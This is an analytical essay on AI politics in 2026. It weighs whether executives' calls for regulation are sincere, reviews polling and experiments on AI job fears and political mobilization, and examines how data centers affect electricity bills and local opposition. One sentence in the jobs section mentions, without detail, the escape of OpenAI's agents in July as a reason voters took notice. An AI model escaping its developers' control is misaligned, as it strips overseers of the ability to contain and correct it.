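This was not a controlled experiment, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI dehumanizes them, and it acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. Focus groups are also small and don't represent the country. Engagious's summary doesn't give the number of participants or name a client. The firm seems to have written it for people who want regulation, since it offers them a "compelling narrative" for safety rules and dismisses the opposing script as full of weak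 arguments.

Still, it makes sense that people would respond differently to an executive's forecast than to a real event. To accept a forecast, people have to trust the forecaster's knowledge and honesty. They need less trust to believe that an incident happened, although the public learned of this one because OpenAI disclosed it.

In the first round, participants supported six measures, including government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly.

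### Should people believe a warning against the speaker's own interest?

VandeHei and Allen end their account of the November appeals with "Maybe we should believe them." Their reasoning is that companies normally fight limits on their business, so it means something when they ask for them. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. People rarely ask for something that would hurt them unless they have a good reason.
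2. Strict AI rules would hurt the companies whose leaders are asking for them.
3. The leaders' reason is therefore probably that they really fear what they are building.
4. They know the technology better than almost anyone.
5. The danger is therefore probably real.

An executive's request for regulation is more convincing evidence of fear when executives who aren't afraid of AI rarely make the same request. Imagine 100 executives, half of whom truly fear AI. Suppose 80% of the fearful ones ask for strict rules, but only 20% of the others do, because rules are costly. Then 40 sincere and 10 insincere executives ask for them, and a listener can be 80% confident that any one of them is sincere. But if the rules would also be profitable, perhaps 60% of the unafraid executives would ask for them. There would then be 40 sincere requests and 30 insincere ones, and the listener's confidence would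 drop to 57%.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the second premise matters. A company might gain from sounding alarmed, since warning that its product could take over the internet also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Berkowitz suggests another motive, that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

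A company that sincerely asks for regulation can also benefit from it. Each developer may want to slow down but fear that its rivals won't, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. A law that binds all of them lets each company slow down without falling behind the others.

Even if executives are completely sincere, their warnings could be wrong. An executive may know exactly how a model behaves in tests but misjudge what it could do to the world in a year. Executives who have spent their careers worrying about AI may also read too much into one incident.

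### Do large companies gain from rules that small rivals can't afford?

Sacks's argument is also about costs, but he thinks they fall mostly on other people:

1. Many costs of following the rules are fixed, which means that a small company pays about as much as a large one.
2. A large company can absorb such costs more easily.
3. The rules would apply to small companies too.
4. Large companies would therefore gain an advantage over small ones.
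5. They are asking for the rules because of that advantage.
6. The public should therefore reject the rules.

The first two premises are sound. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, they take 0.1% of revenue at a company that brings in $10 billion and all of it at a start-up that brings in $10 million. Sacks worries especially about the many small custom models that businesses build for their own use.

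The third premise is more doubtful. Amodei's November principles apply to frontier models, and the legal publication Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly called for lighter burdens on smaller companies that aren't at the frontier. Which companies a law covers would depend on how it defines "frontier", since a loose definition could include a start-up that adapts someone else's advanced model, while a strict one would exempt almost everyone. But exempting small companies has a drawback, because safety advocates have long warned about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

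The argument also fits some proposals better than others. Audits have fixed costs, which are harder for small companies to bear. But a 60-to-90-day wait would hurt the company with the best model most and give everyone else time to catch up, so it would be a poor way to crush start-ups. A limit on progress across the whole industry is easier to suspect, because it could stop a fast-moving rival from overtaking today's leaders.

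The last two steps don't follow from the others. A company can benefit from a rule and still want it for another reason, just as a locksmith can sincerely recommend better locks. A rule that helps large companies may also be worth having if it prevents enough harm, so voters would have to weigh the added safety against the loss of competition.

### How to tell sincere proposals from self-serving ones

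Sacks's dare in September was a useful test, because actions that cost money are harder to fake than essays. Anthropic has since taken some. It has started working with embedded evaluators, begun waiting 14 days after training each new model before using it for research on improving future models, and delayed the training of its next model from November to January. The 14-day wait is between a sixth and a quarter of the one Amodei wants the law to require. These steps are evidence of some sincerity, though a short delay may also be cheap advertising. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

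A company that failed the test might still be telling the truth. If it faces a prisoner's dilemma, it may refuse to slow down alone but still want a law that slows everyone.

A company's lobbying can reveal more, especially where its private requests differ from its public ones. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reported that a dozen congressional aides were flown to Austin, Texas, to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Google can want this and still support Hassabis's call for oversight if it wants one strong federal law instead of many state ones, but not if its lobbyists also work to weaken the federal law. Official lobbying reports can't settle this by themselves, because they show which bills a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but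 not which side it took.

Draft laws are better evidence because they show what a company would actually put in the rules. In June, Anthropic said in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that preemption of state laws should be "surgical" and leave subjects such as child safety to the states. In October, a bill Anthropic had drafted leaked and caused a backlash (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*). Curi writes that the bill included preemption, which Anthropic had broadly opposed, and that a senior policy official at the company later walked back parts of it. Anthropic answered that it opposes preemption only when no rigorous federal rules would replace the state ones. That fits its June position, so whether the draft was a betrayal depends on how many state laws it would have overridden and how strong the federal rules were.

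According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei has since said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that he hadn't read it and that his team had gone further than intended. If so, the episode looks more like carelessness than a plot, though carelessness is still a concern in a company that wants to help write the law.

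Election spending offers a similar check. A company that asks for strict rules but funds campaigns against the candidates who propose them probably doesn't want the rules. Researchers would need to trace the money to particular companies and executives, because people in the AI industry disagree about regulation.

### Is distrust of the messenger a reason to reject the rule?

An executive's motives for supporting a rule usually don't determine whether the rule is good. For example, whether independent testing catches dangerous models doesn't depend on what Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei hopes to gain from it. Rejecting a rule because its sponsor seems untrustworthy can also backfire. If nothing replaces the rule, the company keeps making its own safety decisions, and the people who trust it least have the most reason to object to that. Amodei has written of his own industry that "no one should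 trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

Distrust matters for the parts of a proposal that outsiders can't easily check. An AI company knows far more than Congress about what its models can do, so it could suggest a test that it knows its own model will pass. People who distrust the company should therefore want someone else to choose the tests and the testers. They could also prefer a different solution, such as the product liability that Sacks favors, if it would work for harms too large for any company to pay for.

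One practical way to judge a company's proposal is to ask whether each clause would still protect the public if the company were as selfish as its critics believe. A government power to block dangerous models easily passes this test. Embedded evaluators pass if the company can't choose or fire them. Preemption fails if the federal rules are weak, because the company would escape state laws and face little federal oversight.

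Anthropic's October draft also defined an AI catastrophe as an incident that kills at least 50 people, which critics attacked. But Curi notes that California and other states have defined catastrophes by death toll too. Whether 50 is too many depends on what the law would require after an incident that killed 49, and people can tell that from the bill's text without knowing who wrote it.

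## Do fears about jobs turn into opposition to AI?

Most Americans think AI will reduce the number of jobs, but most workers aren't worried about their own. In March 2026, 70% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would probably reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up nine points from the year before, and nearly half weren't concerned at all.

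The Annenberg Public Policy Center got a higher figure at about the same time, with 41% of employed people worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. Losing some hours is less serious and more likely than having a whole job become obsolete, which probably explains much of the difference.

Annenberg also found that half of employed Democrats were worried, compared with 41% of independents and 32% of Republicans. Differences in occupation probably can't explain the whole 18-point gap between the parties, though Democrats may hold more of the office jobs that AI threatens. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) found that 40% of white-collar workers surveyed in four countries thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Even if every Democrat worked in an office and no Republican did, a difference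 of that size would produce a gap of less than 12 points. Party loyalty may explain some of the rest, since the Republican president is enthusiastic about AI and Democrats have little faith that he will help people who lose their jobs.

Young people have quickly become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In the Gallup survey for Bentley University, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI would reduce the number of US jobs over ten years rose from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026. The share was even higher among those aged 45 to 59, at 84%. Quinnipiac found the most pessimism among adults born after 1996, at 81%, so it isn't clear which generation is the most worried. In both polls, large majorities of almost every age group were pessimistic.

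### How many jobs has AI cost so far?

The visible job losses are small compared with the fears. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI between January and November 2026, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the firm's figures. That is about a fifth of all the cuts they announced, but less than one in a thousand American jobs. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) records that total announced cuts fell by 41% from the same period of 2025.

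The job cuts that employers blamed on AI varied widely by month, with a record 38,579 in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. The November cuts also reached beyond technology companies. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said consumer-goods makers and insurers were now citing AI and tying it to long-term plans, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

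These counts could be too high, because a company may prefer to tell investors that it is automating than that its sales are falling. They could also be too low, because they leave out jobs that a company never advertises and teams that shrink as people leave. As of June, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was eliminating a net total of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, also reports their estimate that construction work linked to data centers had added 319,000 jobs since 2022 beyond the usual trend in construction. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few of them will go to graphic designers or customer-service agents who lose theirs.

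The best evidence of real damage concerns young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers each month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Compared with where it would have been if it had kept pace, employment in the exposed occupations was therefore

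0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 81%

or 19% too low. The shortfall was 15% when they first measured it with data up to July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall, and total employment at these companies grew.

The cause of the gap is less certain than its existence. Some of the gap opened before ChatGPT, it shrinks when the economists account for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) lists other research that finds no distinct fall in junior hiring since chatbots arrived, and cites work by Lambert and Schindler in which remote work explains much of AI's apparent effect in some settings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a gap when they used Lambert and Schindler's data on remote work. According to *The Capability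 Transfer* (2026), the European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to a cooling economy and mismatched skills.

Still, the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it appears in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, but not where they use it as an aid. A slow economy alone wouldn't produce that pattern, so AI is probably responsible for at least part of the gap.

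The payroll records show that companies have mostly stopped hiring young people for these jobs rather than firing those they have. Quinnipiac and Annenberg asked employed people about losing their work, so their questions miss many of the people AI may have hurt most, such as graduates who never got a first job as a programmer.

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reported a broadly stable labor market 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and the unemployment rate was still only 4.1% in October 2026. The 70% could still be right, since they were predicting the future. But so far, people's opinions about AI and jobs mostly reflect what they expect, and few can be reacting to a layoff of their own.

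### From worrying to wanting a policy

A worried employee becomes a political opponent of AI only after holding someone responsible for the losses they expect, favoring a policy that might help, and acting on that view, such as by signing a petition or changing their vote.

Blame for job losses is harder to assign when the cause is technology rather than trade. Someone whose factory moves abroad can blame the company that moved it or the politicians who signed the trade deal, but when a new machine replaces a worker, there is often no one obvious to blame. This may be why Borwein and colleagues (2024) found that promises to protect workers win candidates less support when the threat is automation or AI than when it is offshoring. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) cites that result to help explain why politicians have said so little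 about AI.

AI could turn out to be different from earlier machines because many people already dislike or distrust the leaders of AI companies, and some employers now cite AI when they announce layoffs. But an insurance clerk who loses a job this way might blame the insurer, OpenAI, or the government for allowing it, and the clerk's demands would depend on whom they blamed.

Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, argue that both self-interest and concern for society as a whole probably shape opinions about AI rules. If only self-interest mattered, job fears would give most workers no reason to want regulation, because most aren't worried about their own jobs.

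Anelli and colleagues (2025) studied how workers respond to a threat to their own jobs by showing them videos of a language model performing the task they did most often in their occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues' summary, the videos affected support for measures that restrict technology, such as AI regulation or a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. That makes some sense, because a tax on automation might save a worker's job, whereas redistribution would only soften the loss.

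Opinions about policy can also change without any increase in fear. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, studied 1,041 working-age people in Britain and had some of them use generative AI. Using it improved their opinion of the technology and didn't make them feel that their own jobs were at greater risk. Yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy, perhaps because they saw what AI could do to other people's jobs. The tools were much weaker in 2024, so the same experiment might frighten more people today.

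Fears about jobs can add to the demand for regulation, but many people would want it without them, including some who are optimistic about AI. In Annenberg's spring survey, 83% of people who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country said the government had done too little to regulate it, as did 43% of those who expected a very positive impact.

### Can politicians mobilize people by talking about AI and jobs?

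Battiston and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. At the start, only 24% knew that chatbots work by prediction, but 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

They then gave some respondents a statement of three paragraphs by an imaginary politician. Each person read one of these, chosen at random, or none:

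- An optimistic statement said that AI and automation would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised to promote them.
- A pessimistic statement said that jobs would disappear and working conditions would get worse, and promised to protect workers.
- A balanced statement described the future as uncertain and promised to do both.

Respondents had to correctly answer questions about what they had read before they could continue. They then said whether politicians should intervene, wrote their reasons, picked policies they liked and chose whether to sign one of three petitions with the same arguments as the statements. The table shows how much each statement changed the answers, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

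| Answer | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentioned job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | no significant change |

Without any statement, 64% of people wanted politicians to intervene, and a pessimistic statement about jobs raised that to about 71%. The effects didn't differ significantly between left and right, or between the three countries.

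In the experiment, optimistic and balanced statements about AI made people less willing to sign, while the pessimistic statement had no clear effect in either direction. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is therefore a little too broad, since a party campaigning against AI would presumably use something like the pessimistic statement. Judging by the precision of the other estimates, the experiment could have missed a change of up to about 2.5 points from that statement.

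One likely reason is that the warning mostly changed the minds of optimists. People who already feared for jobs had little to learn from it, while a former optimist may accept the argument after reading three paragraphs but not care enough to join a campaign. Each message had the most effect on people who had believed the opposite, so the messages brought opinions closer together. Political messages don't usually have this effect, and it isn't much use to a politician who wants to rally angry voters.

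The experiment also recorded how little a stated intention is worth. At the end of the survey, people could follow a link to the petition they had chosen on the website Change.org. Of every 1,000 respondents:

- about 430 had said they would sign a petition
- about 30 actually signed one
- about 11 signed the pessimistic one

The balanced petition got 52% of the signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%. Battiston and colleagues calculate that a 3% signing rate across the whole population would mean 6.8 million signatures in the US. That estimate is too high, because most people never get a direct link to a petition right after answering a long list of questions about its subject. But signing is also a poor guide to voting, because it takes extra effort and puts a person's name on a public website, whereas people who are voting anyway can punish a candidate over AI in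 secret and with no extra effort.

The effect on opinions faded too. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people about two months later, those who had read different statements no longer differed in what they wanted politicians to do. Half said they had been politically active on the subject or would be, but mostly they meant talking to family, friends and colleagues. Reading a single statement from a fictional politician is weaker exposure than a real campaign, which repeats its message for months and names an opponent.

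### Do parties still have reason to avoid AI?

When Battiston and colleagues ran their survey, AI barely appeared in party platforms or parties' social media posts in Europe or the US. They offer several explanations. Populist parties look for issues that divide people, but most voters held moderate views on AI. Mainstream parties had trouble using the subject because warnings about AI didn't create much demand for the policies they usually offer. The content of the message also made little difference, since support for regulation and redistribution rose slightly whichever statement people read. It was also unclear who would gain or lose from AI, which made it hard for a party to decide whose side to take.

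This is out of date as a description of American politics. The paper appeared in March 2026, but its data predate the 2024 presidential election. The share of Americans who named AI as a priority in Navigator Research's polls tripled between December 2025 and October 2026. Prominent politicians now propose far-reaching laws, such as the Sanders bill on public ownership of AI companies.

It has also become slightly clearer who gains and who loses from AI. A party that wants to defend people harmed by AI can now point to young people looking for a first job in an office. But economists still disagree about how many of them AI has harmed, and the monthly count of AI layoffs is a shaky basis for a campaign because it fell to about 1,300 one month and jumped to 21,000 the next.

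The claim about moderate voters has held up better. Most signers in 2024 chose the petition to both promote AI and protect workers. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll, only a minority preferred a ban on more powerful systems to mandatory safety standards. Anger at AI has grown, but most people still seem to choose the milder remedy when offered one.

The rise of AI as an issue doesn't prove that job fears mobilize people, because voters have had other reasons to pay attention in 2026, including the escape of OpenAI's agents in July and local fights over data centers. Jobs can also count in AI's favor. Quinnipiac found that 77% of the minority who would support a data center in their community gave job creation as a reason. To find out how much job fears contribute, researchers would have to repeat the experiment now, with a real politician and a named company to blame.

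### Would replacing lost wages calm people down?

If people oppose AI because they fear losing their income, a government could in principle calm them by replacing that income. Jacobs doubts this would be enough. Earlier research linked automation to support for right-wing populist parties, even in countries with generous welfare benefits. Jacobs suggests that benefits replace the pay but not the purpose, companionship and status that people get from a job.

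The theory starts from the income that would persuade someone to give up their job willingly:

*T* = *M* + (*W* − *L*) / *α*

Here *M* is the person's salary, *W* is the value they get from the job apart from money, *L* is the same kind of value they would get from life without it, and *α* is how much they value an extra dollar. Suppose someone earns $60,000 a year, and the purpose and company they find at work are worth $5,000 a year more to them than free time. They would need $65,000 a year to be as well off without the job, so if AI takes it and the government pays their full salary, they are still worse off by the equivalent of $5,000 a year. Someone who prefers free time would need less than their salary.

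To measure this, Jacobs, who works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 people in the UK, the US, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind supported the survey. AI developers have an interest in how people react to losing work, though a warning that money may not make up for the loss is inconvenient for them. The Indian respondents were much more educated and urban than India's workforce, so the results for India are less reliable.

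Jacobs sorted workers by what they valued most in a job. A third cared most about purpose, learning or contributing to society, 26% about pay and benefits, 23% about belonging and meeting people, and 17% about status. The mix was similar for rich and poor and for office and manual workers. Americans were the most likely to care most about pay and benefits, at 38%.

Workers in the survey then said whether they would leave their job for a guaranteed income, starting at 60% of their salary and rising in steps to 120%. A slight majority would leave for 80%, and about three quarters would leave for their full salary. One in five refused even 120%. Refusals were most common among people who worked for a sense of purpose (23%) and least common among those who worked for pay (14%).

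These results modestly support the theory. People who worked for purpose wanted more money to leave their jobs than people who worked for pay. The difference was 4.6% of salary, or about $2,750 a year for someone earning $60,000, when Jacobs counted everyone who refused every offer as wanting 120% of their salary. But most people in every group would take a guaranteed income equal to their salary, and many would take less. Governments rarely offer anything close to that. Unemployment benefits usually replace part of a wage for a limited time, so workers who stay angry despite receiving them may not be getting enough money.

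People who thought AI was likely to replace them also asked for less, by 2 to 4 percentage points of salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. They may have felt they could not bargain, or perhaps pessimistic people both expect the worst and settle for less. Either way, this suggests that income support would appeal to the workers who feel most threatened.

However, the offers in the survey can't measure what workers lose, beyond pay, when a machine takes their job. A translator who chooses to retire early on full pay can still be proud of the work, but one whose employer switches to software learns that the employer no longer thinks the work needs a person.

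People who worked for status accepted the lowest offers, apparently because many had other plans. Asked what they would do with a basic income if they lost their job, 55% said they would look for other paid work or start a business, whereas 79% of those who worked for pay chose rest, hobbies or travel. A guaranteed income suits people who work for status as long as better jobs exist, but their plans can't succeed if AI takes those jobs too.

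### Does a threatened worker vote differently?

At first sight, the results don't support Jacobs's expectation that people who value their work for more than money would react most strongly against AI. Workers who cared most about pay had the most negative view of what AI would do to their country's politics, about 0.2 standard deviations more negative than those who worked for purpose. People who thought AI was likely to replace them were, if anything, less negative about its political effects than people who felt safe.

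These workers' expectations for their industry help explain that second result. Among those who thought AI would replace their job, about half of those who worked for purpose, company or status thought AI would be good for the availability of work in their field, compared with 23% of those who worked for pay. Some people evidently expect AI to take over their current job but also expect to have another one, so counting everyone who expects to be replaced as afraid would overstate the fear.

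The order changed among workers who expected AI to severely harm jobs in their industry. In this group, people who worked for purpose or company were about 0.13 standard deviations more pessimistic about AI's political effects than those who worked for pay. This fits the theory, but the difference is small and concerns people's opinions about AI rather than their actions.

Workers who expected AI to replace them did not differ significantly from other workers in their intention to vote for right-wing or populist parties in any of the four groups surveyed. In Britain, where Jacobs asked more questions, perceived threat was linked to slightly more support for redistribution among workers who valued company at work, by 0.12 standard deviations for each standard deviation of threat. These are only correlations, but if fear for their own jobs were already driving large numbers of workers to the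 populist right, as researchers believe earlier waves of automation did, some sign of it should have appeared among the 5,295 workers in this comparison.

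## How did AI become an issue about the cost of living?

Few Americans have lost their jobs to AI so far, but the data centers that run it have already added to many people's electricity bills. Data centers used about 4.5% of US electricity in 2024 and could use between 9% and 17% by 2030, according to *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026). AI is causing much of that growth, though data centers also store photographs and run websites. Voters care more about prices than about AI. In Navigator Research's October 2026 poll, people most often wanted politicians to focus on inflation and the cost of living.

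### How a data center can raise other people's bills

Data centers can raise their neighbors' electricity bills even though they pay for the power they use. The clearest example is the region served by PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. The region includes much of Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world.

Besides electricity itself, PJM buys "capacity", a power plant owner's promise that the plant will be available when demand is highest. It normally does this three years ahead, in an auction based on a forecast of demand. PJM takes the cheapest offers first, keeps going until it has enough, and pays every plant it selected the price of the last offer it took. When demand grows faster than supply, PJM has to accept more expensive offers, and it pays the higher price to all the selected plants, including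 ones that have been running for decades. Utilities then pass the cost on to their customers.

The table uses auction prices from Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market*, a report by New Jersey's utility regulator. Suppose a home draws 1.5 kilowatts when the grid is busiest. At a price of $269.92 per megawatt per day, its share of the cost is

269.92 × 0.0015 × 365 / 12 ≈ $12.32 a month

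| Year starting in June | Price per megawatt per day | Monthly cost for this home | Share of auction cost due to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $1.32 | – |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $12.32 | 63% |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $15.02 | 45% |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $15.21 | 40% |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $14.83 | 38% |

The shares come from PJM's independent market monitor, which compares each auction with a version that leaves out data centers. Monitoring Analytics (2026) estimated that data centers added $23.1 billion over three auctions, including $9.33 billion in the first, a figure S&P Global (2026) also cites. By July 2026, the total for the last four auctions was $29.4 billion, or 46% of their total cost, according to Utility Dive. These estimates imply that data centers added about $8 a month to the example home's bill in the year from June 2025. The higher capacity price added a similar amount,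 $10 a month, for customers of Pepco, a utility in Washington, D.C., according to Energy-Storage.news.

Some published figures are much larger. Tran (2026), in *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*, divided the $9.3 billion among PJM's households and got $300 to $400 a year per household, but offices, shops and factories pay part of that sum. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, projected that average bills could rise by $70 a month by 2028. For the home in the example, capacity charges would account for less than $14 of that. The rest would have to come from other charges, or from higher capacity prices if PJM lifted its temporary cap.

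Customers are also paying for data centers that may never open. In the December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centers, including $6.2 billion to ones not yet built (Utility Dive). Demand forecasts can fall quickly. PJM had planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 megawatts of extra capacity. But utilities lowered their forecasts for large users, so by early November 2026 analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that 630 megawatts might be enough (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

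High prices have so far attracted few new power plants, which would bring prices down again. The latest auction brought in only 525 megawatts of new or upgraded capacity, while the forecast of peak demand rose by about 2,000 megawatts, according to Power Magazine. Lahvis and colleagues blame slow permits, a worldwide shortage of equipment and the auction itself, which guarantees a price for only one year. Investors need decades to earn back the cost of a gas plant, so a one-year guarantee gives them little reason to build one.

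Data centers can also raise bills by increasing wholesale electricity prices and requiring new power lines. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled what would happen in Texas if all 371 announced data centers were running by 2030. In their main case, households would pay 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or $16.40 more in a month when they used 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase. The other 32% came from new power lines, whose cost Texas shares among all users.

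Many of those data centers will probably never be built, but building fewer wouldn't reduce costs proportionally. With only a quarter of the announced demand, the wholesale part of the increase was still 60% as large. Allowing gas plants next to the data centers made a bigger difference in the model, lowering the total increase to 0.92 cents.

### Why some researchers find that data centers lower rates

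Much of an electricity bill pays for equipment that costs the same however much power flows through it. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on plants and lines and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so that customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for them. A data center then buys another billion. If serving it takes $50 million a year of new equipment, everyone's cost falls to

1.05 / 11 ≈ 9.5 cents

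If expanding the grid takes $200 million, the cost rises to 10.9 cents. The effect on other customers therefore depends on how much the expansion costs.

Watten and colleagues' main estimate is that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered household electricity rates by 3.5% between 2015 and 2024, with a margin of error from 1.4% to 12.1%. Simply comparing states could mislead, because companies may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. The economists therefore used the length of interstate highway that the government planned for each state in 1947. Internet cables tend to follow those highways and data centers follow the cables, but a 1947 road plan shouldn't affect today's electricity prices after accounting for population and the size of the economy.

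That assumption is debatable, since states with long highways may differ from compact ones in climate or fuel supply. When Watten and colleagues compared each state with itself over time, without using the highways, they estimated a fall of only 0.3%. They also say that data centers cut the average household's rates by 6% between 2019 and 2024, but that figure uses their estimate for the whole decade. Their separate estimate for those years implies about 3%. So there is fairly good evidence that data centers didn't raise average rates, but weaker evidence that they lowered them. Two of the three economists work at EPRI, the electric utilities' research institute, and utilities benefit from selling more power.

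These results are consistent with the figures from PJM because the data end in 2024, and PJM's higher capacity prices reached bills in June 2025. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse the effect. Charles River Associates, a consulting firm, also found that data centers had generally not raised retail rates, except in parts of PJM.

Elsewhere, electricity prices rose mostly for other reasons. California's average price climbed nearly 40% from 2021 to 2024, largely because of the cost of wildfires. Inflation explains most of the national increase. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that household rates had risen 33% since 2019, but average rates for all customers had risen only 3% after inflation (Utility Dive (2026)). Households see the 33% increase while companies are announcing enormous data centers nearby. In New Jersey, where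 average bills rose by 17% to 20% in 2025, people had good reason to connect their higher bills with data centers.

### How opinion turned against data centers

The share of Virginia voters who said they would be comfortable with a new data center in their community fell from 69% in March 2023 to 35% three years later, according to Halper, Clement and colleagues, in *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers*. The Washington Post and George Mason University's Schar School asked the same question both times, in samples of about 1,000 registered voters, so this is a real change in opinion. Among Democrats the share fell by 44 points, to 28%. Cardinal News (2026) reported that support in 2023 ranged from 58% on the edge of the suburbs where most of the data centers stand to 79% in the west of the state.

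In Virginia, 57% of people now say data centers have a negative effect on home energy costs, while 14% say the effect is positive. The state has the most data centers, but until 2024 its energy rates had risen about as fast as the national average. The gap between opinion and the data is even wider on taxes. In Loudoun County, 51% of voters thought data centers were making their tax bills worse, although data center revenue has helped the county lower its property tax rate by 30% over a decade. Home values there have also risen, so an owner could pay a lower rate and still get a higher bill.

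Nationally, 71% of Americans oppose an AI data center in their area and 27% favor one, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found only 49% opposed and 21% in favor, even though both organizations were interviewing people in the first half of March 2026. Annenberg offered a neutral answer, which 30% chose, and Gallup didn't. Among people who took a side, opposition was

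49 / (49 + 21) = 70%

in Annenberg's survey and 72% in Gallup's, which is practically the same result.

The neutral option explains less of the difference in strong opposition, which was 48% in Gallup's survey and 31% in Annenberg's. A neutral answer should mostly attract people with mild opinions, so something else probably differed too, such as the wording or earlier questions. About three in ten Americans have no firm view of a local data center, and a developer might still persuade them.

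### What residents object to

When Gallup asked opponents to explain their opposition in their own words, half mentioned the resources that data centers use. Water and energy each came up in 18% of answers, and pollution, including noise, came up in 16%. About a fifth mentioned traffic, land or other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher bills.

Bills are thus only one complaint among several, and perhaps not the main one. Opposition was 73% among people who worried about the supply and price of energy, slightly higher than the 65% among people who didn't. The gap was much larger for worry about the environment, at 78% and 52%. Still, someone who mentions energy use may be thinking of their bill. When pollsters ask about bills directly, as in Virginia, most people say data centers raise them.

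Complaints about water make more sense in some places than in others. Data centers use far less water than farms, but they can strain supplies in dry areas or damage nearby wells. In Newton County, Georgia, residents near a Meta data center reported that their wells ran dry or became contaminated soon after construction began. Noise and land use matter most to neighbors. In one Loudoun County neighborhood, Amazon's buildings are as close as 50 feet to houses.

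Jobs are the main argument in favor of data centers, mentioned by 55% of supporters in Gallup's survey. Construction employs many people, but a finished data center employs few. Local governments also often give up tax revenue to attract one. A poll reported by VCU News in July 2026 found that 72% of Virginia voters opposed the state's sales tax exemption for data centers.

Secrecy makes people suspicious of the benefits a company promises. Technology companies often have local officials sign nondisclosure agreements, which hide a project's demand for water and power until the deal is nearly done. In Hermantown, Minnesota, officials had discussed a Microsoft data center for over a year before residents found out from public records. In a Virginia poll reported by Augusta Free Press, 88% of respondents said local governments shouldn't keep details of such projects from the public.

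### Do people oppose the building, AI or the owners?

People often oppose large facilities near their homes, whatever happens inside them. In Gallup's March survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Data centers are even less popular, but the difference may not come from dislike of AI, since a nuclear plant at least produces electricity. In Gallup's follow-up survey, only a minority of data center opponents gave AI itself as their reason.

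Opposition to data centers also seems to extend beyond people's own areas. In August 2026, six in ten likely voters in Pennsylvania said they didn't want the US to build AI data centers at all, according to a poll by The Inquirer (2026), The New York Times and Siena University. Just over half of Republicans supported building them. But when Gallup asked about people's own areas, 63% of Republicans were opposed, as Teirstein and Yoder reported. Some Republicans apparently support building data centers in the US but not near where they live.

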